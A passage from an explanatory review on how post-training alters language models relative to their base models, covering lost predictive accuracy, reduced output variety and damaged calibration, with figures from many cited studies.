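Li and colleagues then drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that base and tuned models used a similar variety of short phrases, and still found far more long repeats in the tuned models. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens for a prompt appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers. About a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. The researchers aligned the answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA and proteins. For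 a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the tuned model's answers contained the same long passages in the same order, with freer wording in between. The base model's answers had no such shared structure. Li and colleagues call the shared passages *anchor spans* and suggest that they work like an outline.

### Newer models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 confirm the gap, which seems to be wider in the newest models. In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) tested how well open models compress text. This amounts to measuring log loss, because the best code for a token uses about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. Post-training worsened prediction on a mixture of books, web pages, computer code and papers, more so in recent models.

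For Seed-OSS-36B, a model from ByteDance, their score for compression relative to computation fell from 0.1763 to 0.1600 after post-training. By their formula, this corresponds to a rise in log loss from 2.61 to about 3.20 bits per token, or in perplexity from 6.1 to 9.2. The same researchers measured 2.75 bits for the Qwen3 base model with 14 billion weights and 3.24 for the one with 1.7 billion. Post-training therefore raised the loss of Seed-OSS by more than the difference between two Qwen3 models, one about eight times the size of the other.

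Some of the increase in prediction error could come from sharpening, which makes a network's predictions more extreme without changing how it ranks the tokens. Yuan and colleagues sharpened the predictions of another base model, Qwen3-8B, by running it at a temperature of 0.7, and its log loss rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits.

When the text records human behaviour, sharpening explains only part of why tuned models predict it worse. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* uses transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants, and scores each model by its log loss on what the participants did. The tuned models' most likely response matched the human one less often than the base models' did, which would not happen if tuning only made models more confident. On average, tuning worsened predictions modestly, by 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned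 models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Across four generations of instruction-tuned Qwen models, however, the effect grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, while the base models improved.

Further training does not always have this effect. The same paper reports results for Centaur, a model tuned on human responses from some of these experiments. In experiments outside its training, Centaur predicted people's responses 0.28 standard deviations better than it had before tuning. Centaur was trained to match what people do, so this result agrees with the algebra: whether prediction gets worse depends on what developers train for.

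A tuned model can also predict people better where they behave as raters would approve. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. They correlated the probability a model gave to each choice with what the person chose. The base model won 213 comparisons and the tuned model won 22. Prompt format did not explain the difference. Base models still won about five times as often when both models received plain text, and when both received the tuned model's chat format.

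The result reversed for games that people play only once, where tuned models won about four times as often as base models, and for choices between lotteries, where they won about twice as often. Tuned models also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues argue that people stay closer to the textbook solution in these simpler cases, and that tuning shifts predictions towards it. Once players have a history, they retaliate, return favours and build reputations, and the tuned models predict this behaviour poorly.

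Averages over ordinary text hide similar exceptions. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that the perplexity of the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights was more than 4 points above its base model's, and that of a preference-tuned OLMo nearly 3 points above. The study's automatic search also found 26 kinds of wording that one of the two Llama models predicted better than the other. The chat model was better on 17 of them, including conversational phrases, and the base model was better on others, such as source attributions and archival formatting. A tuned model can therefore predict particular conversational phrases better than its base model but whole conversations worse, as Li and colleagues found.

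The stage of post-training that does the most harm is harder to identify. Yuan and colleagues suspect advanced reinforcement learning, but comparing a base model with a finished assistant measures the combined effect of every stage. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) isolates reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. As training went on, the solutions that the base model had written became less probable, whether they were right or wrong.

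*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests how closely a model's choices follow a target distribution over many calls. The base models were already unreliable at this task, but in the OLMo 2 family the distance from the target grew at every successive training stage. It also grew in Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose public description mentions imitation but no RLHF. Preference tuning is therefore one of several causes of the decline, and the penalised objective explains only the part due to preference tuning.

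### Is the ability destroyed or only unused?

Higher perplexity might mean that post-training erased what the network had learnt about text, or that the weights still hold this information but the network's ordinary output no longer reflects it.

Li and colleagues tried to restore the tuned models' ability to predict text by training them further on text from the nine collections. They gave the base models the same extra training, and the tuned models still predicted less accurately, even on conversations. This shows that recovery is not trivial, but it doesn't rule recovery out. The base models were improving too, so a tuned model could have regained its base model's original perplexity and still predicted worse than that base model did after the extra training.

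VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) describes how Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Meta, tried to recover a base model's behaviour in August 2025. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss-20b as a reasoning assistant, without its base model. Morris first tried prompting, which did not work. He then reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a very small change to them might bring it out.

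Morris added an adapter, a small set of trainable numbers that modify existing weights, to three of the network's layers. The adapter had about 60 million numbers, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion, according to *gpt-oss-20b-base*, which he published under the username jxm. He trained the adapter to predict web text for 1,500 steps of 16 passages each. If every passage was the maximum length, that was just under 200 million tokens, whereas the main pretraining run for Olmo 3 used 5.5 trillion.

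The altered network wrote like a base model. Given "What is the capital of France?", it went on to ask who the president of Peru was and how many ounces there are in a pound, much like the base model that Lambert describes. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books that Morris tried. The sample of web text was so small that it is very unlikely to have taught the network those passages, so they had probably remained in the weights through post-training.

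Morris says he recovered the base model's "*distribution* with some error" and does not claim to have recovered its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error, because the original base model is not public, and Morris's published description gives no perplexity comparison. VentureBeat reports that the network sometimes still acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt looks like a conversation between a human and an assistant, and describes this as a trace of the assistant. This is weak evidence of incomplete recovery, since a true base model may do the same if its training text includes such conversations.

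Another approach is to count how many weights change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after preference tuning or reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, the figure was 86%. Training models to imitate good answers left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. When the researchers repeated two of the training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost exactly the same networks.

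These figures suggest that preference tuning leaves most of the base model in place, but they depend on the test for whether a weight has changed. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a stricter test and puts the share of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning at 36% to 92%. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the pattern largely to rounding. Reinforcement learning computes updates for nearly all the weights, but most are so small that they are rounded away, because the usual 16-bit number format cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight.

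A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. With imitation, they needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Thirteen numbers cannot contain much mathematics, so the skill must have been almost entirely in the network already, and training made the network use it.

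Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes, though sparse, occur in nearly every layer and are close to full rank, so no small set of directions can summarise them. Morris's adapter made rank-16 changes to three layers, so it cannot have undone post-training weight by weight. It must have produced similar behaviour through different weight changes, which is consistent with his claim to have recovered the distribution but not the weights.

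Tuning seems to remove some information. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) tests how highly models rank the right specialist terms in economics and other fields. Base models generally did better than their chat versions, although Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 1.5B lost less from tuning and occasionally improved. In the same study, perplexity tracked the quality of base models well but was unreliable for tuned ones, so a rise in perplexity after tuning is a poor measure of how much knowledge the network has lost.

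Imitation may cause more of the forgetting than reinforcement learning does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) trained models both ways and tested them on other tasks, where imitation caused larger drops in performance. Reinforcement learning uses answers the network wrote itself, so it needs to change the network's behavior less.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) surveys this literature, including 2024 work by Kotha and colleagues, who concluded that further training skews a network's inference about which task it faces and does not erase its abilities. Morris's result fits this explanation well. A network that has come to treat almost any text as a request for help will predict a quiz sheet badly, even if it could continue one once that expectation shifted. The terminology results and the failed retraining by Li and colleagues suggest that this explanation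 is incomplete. Repeating Morris's procedure on an assistant with a public base model, such as Olmo 3, and comparing perplexities would show how much remains to be explained.

### Does an agent have to predict itself?

Li and colleagues think that better training methods will not remove the trade-off entirely. They begin by noting that a prompt leaves most features of a reply open. A base model samples from the many documents that could follow, and it may sample something odd along the way. It then continues from its own mistake, which makes further mistakes more likely. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, only about 5% of 300-token replies would avoid one.

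If the future is random whatever an agent does, the agent gains nothing by planning. An agent that can choose what happens next does at least as well as one whose choices have random results. When a network writes, what happens next is mostly its own later output, so it can work towards a distant goal only if it can predict what it will write. It therefore has to reduce uncertainty about its own text, whereas a predictor has to preserve the uncertainty of other people's text. Li and colleagues conclude that a network of fixed capacity must give up some of its ability to predict in order to plan, and vice versa.

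There is good evidence that tuned models predict their own upcoming text. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear readout on the internal activations of Llama 2 7B to guess tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. The readout was more accurate for the tuned model on its own text than for the base model on its own text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tuned models' upcoming tokens may be easier to predict because these models write more predictable text. The result would fit a network that plans, but also one that has become repetitive.

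Even if assistants do need to predict themselves, they don't have to predict other text badly. A network's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so it could be confident after the marker that opens the assistant's turn and uncertain in the middle of a newspaper article. The tuned models already behave somewhat like this, as they are highly confident in their own text but not in text by people.

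If an adapter with 0.3% of a network's weights can turn an assistant back into something close to a base model, a network could hold both ways of writing with little extra capacity. This counts against limited capacity, the one remaining reason for a trade-off. The evidence from Seed-OSS also counts against it. Its developers released two base models, one with synthetic instruction data in its pretraining and one without, and Yuan and colleagues measured almost identical compression in the two. Learning to predict an assistant's kind of text made the model practically no worse at predicting everything else.

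The argument does hold when the same words could precede either the assistant's own reply or someone else's. A network has only one set of probabilities after a given prompt. Unless the prompt indicates whose reply comes next, the network cannot give answer A both 98.8%, the rate at which it gives that answer itself, and 60%, the rate at which other writers do. A network with its own way of answering must therefore predict transcripts of other assistants' conversations somewhat less well. Wikipedia articles and news stories create no such conflict, so the worse predictions there look like a side effect of current training methods.

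## Loss of variety in what the network writes

In the three-answer example, tuning lowered the chance that two samples would be different, from 54% to 2.4%. Each answer was a single token, so two different answers always differed in both wording and meaning. Longer answers can be worded differently but have the same content. A set of answers can also vary in content without resembling what people would write.

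### Three kinds of variety

Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a language model how a random resident of a town travels to work. In the town, 60% of people drive, 30% take the bus and 10% cycle. The table compares three invented models by how often two answers from the same model differ, and by the share of answers that would have to change to match the town's percentages.

| Model's answers | Differ in wording | Differ in meaning | Would have to change |
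|---|---|---|---|
| Always driving, never in the same words | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Three stock sentences, used equally often | 67% | 67% | 27% |
| Three stock sentences, used 60%, 30% and 10% of the time | 54% | 54% | 0% |

The model that always describes driving has the most *variety of wording* but no *variety of meaning*. The model that divides its answers equally has more variety of meaning than the town, but its *match to the population's spread of answers* is poor.

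Match also depends on which answers are common. A model that answered "bicycle" 60% of the time and "car" 10% would be exactly as varied as the town but wrong about most of its residents. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) distinguish statistical spread from the presence of different perspectives, and say they measure only the spread.

Researchers usually measure variety of wording by counting distinct short sequences of words. To measure variety of meaning, they use a separate network to convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar content get similar numbers. They then average the distances between pairs of answers, or sort the answers into groups.

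### The "mode collapse" episode

Much of the early discussion goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. The term "mode collapse" came from work on an older type of generative network, which often learns to produce only a few kinds of output. Janus applied it to text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked it "are bugs real?", its reply was almost always that there was no one answer to the question, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

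Readers suggested that tuning had only lowered the model's effective temperature, so janus tried raising it. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text stayed close to the same template, then soon broke down into nonsense. The favoured token was so much more probable than the rest that flattening the probabilities produced nonsense before it produced sensible alternatives. Janus also changed words in the middle of an answer and had the model continue from there. The model usually returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word.

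In the post's original title, janus blamed RLHF. Eleven days later, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus had discussed the model with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had pointed out the mistake. A reader then pointed to OpenAI's new description of its models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations, as well as model-written answers that raters had scored seven out of seven.

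The behaviour that janus recorded was real, but it came from imitation. Another reader pointed out that the highly rated answers came from a mix of earlier models, and that if RLHF had narrowed some of those, text-davinci-002 could have copied the narrowness. OpenAI had not published enough about its data for outsiders to check. Its next model, text-davinci-003, did go through RLHF and did not have the same strong bias towards 97.

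In 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitation and then with RLHF. The RLHF stage greatly reduced the variety of summaries of the same post, in both wording and meaning, though the summaries contradicted one another about as often as before. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, by a smaller amount. When the researchers drew 16 summaries from the imitation-trained model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, summaries of different posts stayed as varied as before. The reward model's preferences therefore could not explain the whole effect.

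Kirk and colleagues found that variety fell further when they strengthened the penalty. This conflicts with the algebra of the penalised objective, which implies that a stronger penalty should keep the tuned model closer to its starting point. They also found no meaningful loss of variety in models tuned for general instructions, and suspected that their measures did not suit long answers. Their starting model had already been tuned by imitation, so the experiment does not show how much variety the base model had.

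### How much variety tuning removes

Later studies compared tuned models with base models directly. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* reports a pilot test of Llama-3-8B on open-ended requests from real chatbot users. Ten samples from the base model fell into an average of 8.13 groups by meaning, compared with 2.58 for the tuned model. A separate reward model gave the base model's answers an average score of 1.28 and the tuned model's 7.62. The paper summarises these results as 3.15 times the diversity for the base model and 5.95 times the quality for the tuned model.

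The diversity ratio compares two counts, but the quality ratio has no clear meaning. Because a reward model learns from comparisons, only the differences between its scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would leave all its preferences unchanged and reduce the ratio from 5.95 to 1.56. The scores show that the reward model strongly preferred the tuned answers, but they cannot establish that tuning gained more in quality than it lost in variety.

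Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found a similar gap in Qwen3-14B, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Ten answers to the same question formed 9.26 groups on average for the base model and 3.58 for the tuned one. Liu calls the groups semantic, but formed them by how many pairs of adjacent characters the answers shared, so the figures mainly describe wording. Liu also limited answers to 40 tokens. On a subset of 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the tuned model's average from 3.02 groups to 8.30. Some of this increase occurs because longer texts on the same subject share a smaller proportion of their character pairs.

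Liu also used embeddings to group a tuned model's answers to all 790 questions by meaning. On 79% of the questions, all the answers fell into a single group, compared with 40% when they were grouped by shared characters. On 322 questions, the wording varied but the meaning did not. For example, when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model explained in ten different ways that they pass harmlessly through the body. The 79% figure depends on how similar two answers must be to count as the same, and reasonable thresholds gave figures from 60% to 92%.

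The size of the loss also depends on the model. On the same 200 questions and by the same character-based count, Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 7.87 groups. Tülu 3, with 8 billion weights, produced 9.31, against 9.46 for its Llama 3.1 base model, so its full post-training barely reduced variety of wording.

### Which stage of training causes it

To find where variety disappears, Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, saved at different points in training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. The table shows how much variety of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the variety in the base model's answers.

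| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think, the reasoning version, lost most of its variety during imitation, when it learned from about 2.3 million answers written by only two other models. Instruct started from Think's imitation-trained weights and then imitated answers from a wider range of sources. This restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Preference tuning then removed much of the restored variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the training answers affects when variety disappears. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because Instruct's data also left out written reasoning and its training began from a network that had already lost variety.

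The RL-Zero models were trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no penalty for drifting from it, and kept most of their variety. They also improved less. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on a single try, compared with 93% for Think, and a judging model rated their stories no higher than the base model's.

These results help explain the 2022 correction. Imitating narrow examples can severely narrow a network's output, so text-davinci-002 could behave as it did without RLHF. Preference tuning reduces variety further in some training recipes but has little effect in others, where imitation has already removed most of it. In the Zephyr family of models, Liu measured similar drops at the two stages, from 9.28 groups to 8.63 after imitation and then to 8.01 after DPO.

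Switching off Think's written reasoning did not bring the variety back, though it lowered accuracy on harder tasks.

### Removing errors and removing alternatives

Some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes. Olmo 3's base model solved the school problems on only 56% of single tries, and there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right. A model that stops making those mistakes becomes less varied, but this loss of variety does no harm.

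Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect by measuring variety again among correct answers only. In one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the drop remained, so nearly all the lost variety had come from wrong answers. The share remaining was 38% in another set, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% in a test of following precise formatting instructions. Tuning had also removed many correct alternatives, then, in proportions that varied widely by task.

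The same calculation is impossible for stories, because they have no correct answer. Among 16 stories written from one prompt, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. This number is 1 when all the stories are identical and 16 when they have nothing in common. The score for variety of wording, however, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think. The base model's low score may be partly due to the low temperature of 0.6, which tends to make base models repeat phrases. A judging model picked the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

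On questions about contested values, the variety of meaning in Think's answers fell by 78%. Its answers to the same question still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, but the measurements don't show whether this reflects a range of opinions or inconsistency.

### Randomness, games and poems

It is easier to test whether a model matches a distribution when the right distribution is known exactly. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. All the models gave 7 most often. Answers from base Llama 3.1 were still fairly close to uniform, while those from the tuned versions were roughly ten or more times as far from it.

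When asked for ten random numbers at once, the tuned models used each number about equally often overall, and the larger Tülu 3 models came closer to uniform than the base model did. But the tuned models got these proportions right by avoiding repeats, so their sequences misrepresented the random process. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats, and contain none only about once in 650 tries. The base models' sequences also most often had three repeats, whereas the tuned models' most often had none.

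Unpredictability helps a player win at rock paper scissors and hide and seek. Models played both games against a program that could read the probabilities of their next move and chose the best reply. In hide and seek, a player who hid at random would escape about 86% of the time. The base model with 70 billion weights escaped 75.5% of the time, and Meta's own tuned version 31%. Among the smaller models, the finished Tülu 3 did worst, escaping 22.4% of the time against its base model's 66.9%. The same 8-billion-weight model had kept nearly all its variety of wording in Liu's test, so a model can vary its wording and still be predictable in a game.

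West and Potts also had people rank four-line poems by the 70-billion-weight base model and two tuned versions. For each of four topics, people ranked 15 poems separately for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. A base-model poem ranked first for originality on all four topics, for preference on one, and for pleasantness on none. The base model's poems also had the lowest median rank for preference. Across all the poems, preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The comparison was small, but it suggests why preference tuning might favour pleasant poems over original ones.

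### By which standard lost variety is a fault

A network judged as a predictor should be exactly as varied as the text it predicts. The model that divided its answers equally among car, bus and bicycle was too varied, so log loss would penalise it.

The assistant's standard depends on what people need. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water at sea level gains nothing from a different second answer. Variety is also a poor way to convey uncertainty. If the chance of rain is 80%, a good assistant tells everyone that it will probably rain, rather than promising rain to four people in five and sunshine to the fifth. An assistant should refuse some requests every time, such as a request for working malware. West and Potts add that becoming predictable in competitive games may make a model safer, since people often use mixed strategies where deception is an advantage.

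Even a user who wants one right answer can lose the chance to catch an error by asking again. When all ten samples agree, the user can't tell from their agreement whether the answer is right. On TruthfulQA, Karouzos and colleagues found that every model was less accurate when they took the most common of its 16 answers than when they took its single best guess, because the samples converged on the misconception.

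Other users need several answers from the start. A programmer who can test 16 candidate programs, for example, needs only one that works. Instruct is the better assistant for this programmer, even though it is less reliable on a single try. On one set of programming problems, Think solved more with one try (87.7% versus 81.2%), but Instruct solved more with 16 tries (98.2% versus 95.7%).

A novelist looking for plots is in a similar position, though she also cares about quality. If everything the tuned model offers is usable, ten samples give her 2.58 usable ideas by the Llama-3-8B figures. Ten samples from the base model give her 8.13 ideas, but at least 32% of these must be usable for her to do better with that model, and for many requests they may not be. She may be able to get usable variety by combining the two models. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*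 describes a program that switches between a base model and a tuned one as it writes. In one version, the base model supplies the next word where it is uncertain, and the tuned model supplies punctuation and formatting. With its best switching rule, the program improved a joint measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest rival methods that needed no retraining, and human judges supported the result.

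Standard preference tuning cannot reward the variety the novelist wants, because it scores each answer separately and variety is a property of a set of answers. If two plots are equally good, the reward is the same whether the network writes each half the time or always writes the same one. The tuned stories could therefore win 97% of their comparisons while becoming much more alike.

A survey designer who wants simulated respondents needs their answers to match the population's, so the network has to meet the predictor's standard. An assistant could instead estimate the percentage of people who would give each answer, since tuned models can often describe a distribution that they cannot sample from. That would be enough to forecast the totals but not to produce a thousand separate, lifelike replies.

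The remaining harm affects the public as a whole, and no single user would notice it. A cover letter may be excellent on its own but lose its value when an employer receives forty like it. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that tuned models' prose now sounds the same, and that some models would not write unrhymed poems. Karouzos and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote or brainstormed with tuned models produced more similar work. If an assistant should serve its users as a group, it can fall short even when each of them is satisfied.

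Both standards therefore require some variety. A predictor needs whatever variety its text has, including errors and dull repetitions. An assistant needs variety wherever its users want several good answers or many people will read what it writes. Losing correct solutions or different stories is a fault in both, but losing wrong answers is a fault only in a predictor.

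## Calibration, which both standards ask for

An assistant can give up much of a base model's variety without serving its users any worse, but it seems to need calibration. A good predictor's probabilities match how often things happen, and an honest assistant should be able to tell people how likely it is to be right. If post-training damages calibration, it seems to make the network worse by both standards.

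### Text and truth, tokens and words

Calibration about text can differ from calibration about truth because a common answer may be wrong, as the three-answer example showed. The two roughly coincide on questions that most writers answer correctly, so researchers can use exam questions to test both at once. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, says that even a base model may well be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

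*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes between confidence measured from the probabilities a network gives to tokens, confidence stated in words ("I am 80% sure"), and confidence expressed through behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. Users normally see only the words and the behaviour. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

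A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated about tokens, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that they mostly write gibberish. Their probabilities therefore don't indicate whether a statement is true.

An assistant may have the opposite problem. Suppose its best answer to each of many questions has an 80% chance of being right, and it always gives that answer and adds "but I'm only about 80% sure". It assigns the answer's tokens a probability close to 100%, so a researcher who reads those probabilities will record about 20 points of overconfidence, even though the confidence stated in the reply is accurate.

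Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that no single reply expresses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong and none hedged, so a reader had to compare the replies to tell that the model was guessing.

The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort predictions by confidence into bins, often ten of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, the gap is 20 points.

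A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong, as when it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% for every answer. Many researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It measures both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

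### Before and after tuning

The best-known comparison comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and compared the probability it gave each letter from A to D with how often that letter was right. The base model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007, or less than one percentage point. After post-training it was 0.074, so the model's probabilities had become a worse guide to the right answers. The same report credits RLHF with a large improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on which the base model had done only slightly better than GPT-3.5.

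Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. Later evidence comes mainly from models with public weights, and the strongest assistants may behave differently.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) tests six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. To separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, it tests each tuned model both with a plain prompt and with the markers that separate the user's and assistant's turns. The table averages the results over the six pairs.

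| | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| ECE from the probabilities of A to D | 6.2 points | 19.3 points | 22.0 points |
| ECE from a stated percentage | 39.3 points | 54.8 points | 60.8 points |
| ECE from a phrase such as "somewhat high" | 34.0 points | 45.3 points | 50.1 points |

Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1, and the chat format raised both slightly further. The average Brier score also worsened, from 0.153 to 0.217 with the plain prompt, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the overconfidence. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. With the plain prompt, ECE rose from 5.7 to 8.0 points in the largest Llama model and from 6.2 to 38.4 in the smallest Gemma model.

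The tuned models' stated confidence was worse calibrated than their base models' in every pair, whether they gave percentages or phrases. However, the test is severe because the model must rate all four options in turn, and three of them are wrong. A model that answered "100%" every time would have an ECE of 75 points. The tuned models averaged 61, which may partly reflect a tendency to agree with whatever answer they see. That is a different fault from misjudging an answer they chose.

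The design of the test may also explain a conflict with earlier work. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) asked tuned OpenAI models for a guess and the probability that it was right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that it found this stated confidence better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, but in their own results stated percentages are much worse.

They also found that confidence depended on who seemed to have given the answer. The tuned models' average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they asked, when the same answer was presented as the assistant's own rather than the user's. An answer's truth doesn't depend on who gave it, so the extra confidence cannot reflect a difference in accuracy. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points without retraining.

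### Why training on log loss produces calibration

It is surprising that base models are calibrated about answers, since pretraining scores their predictions of tokens. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens but give the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues set out to explain how models could become calibrated about answers without being trained for it.

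They measured confidence by drawing 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouping those that meant the same. For mathematics, a program extracted and compared the final answers. For most other answers, a second language model did the grouping. A model's confidence is the share of its answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model is 70% confident in Paris. The model counts as right if the largest group matches the correct answer.

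The explanation starts from what a miscalibrated model could gain. Suppose that on one set of questions a model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by 0.64 and rescale, and that answer's share falls from 70% to 60%. Wordings with the same meaning keep their relative probabilities, so the only part of the log loss that changes is the part that depends on whether the favourite answer is right. It falls from

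−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats

to

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, could lower its log loss. So if a model is miscalibrated, some such adjustment would lower its log loss.

The rest of their explanation is a conjecture. They assume that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Correcting its confidence is easy only if the network can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to give each answer. It doesn't need to identify the correct answer. To test this, they trained small adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the models' own final answers to school mathematics problems. Where the adapter predicted the answers well, the model also tended to be well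 calibrated.

The wider experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of answer, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly all well calibrated on trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Even those with under a billion weights were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

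The researchers tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one tuned by imitation, and one tuned by imitation and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. This fits the theory, since imitation uses log loss and DPO does not. DPO favours the preferred answer in the same way whether answers like it are right 60% of the time or 99%, so nothing in its objective stops the model's confidence from exceeding its accuracy.

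Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, also broke calibration in mathematics, even in base models, so post-training is not the only cause of poor calibration. It made base models underconfident. A model counts as 60% confident if 30 of its 50 solutions reach the same answer, but on school problems the most common answer was almost always right. The theory allows for this, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it beforehand. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

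Imitation can also harm calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models by imitation alone and found significantly worse calibration on MMLU. The two results are compatible, because the theory predicts calibration only on material like the training text, and an exam may differ a good deal from the example answers used for tuning. Huang and colleagues reduced the harm with label smoothing, which trains the network to put slightly less than all its probability on the demonstrated token and spread the rest over the vocabulary. Label smoothing had almost no effect on accuracy, but it improved calibration much less in their smaller Llama 3 models.

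### Does a change of standard explain the damage?

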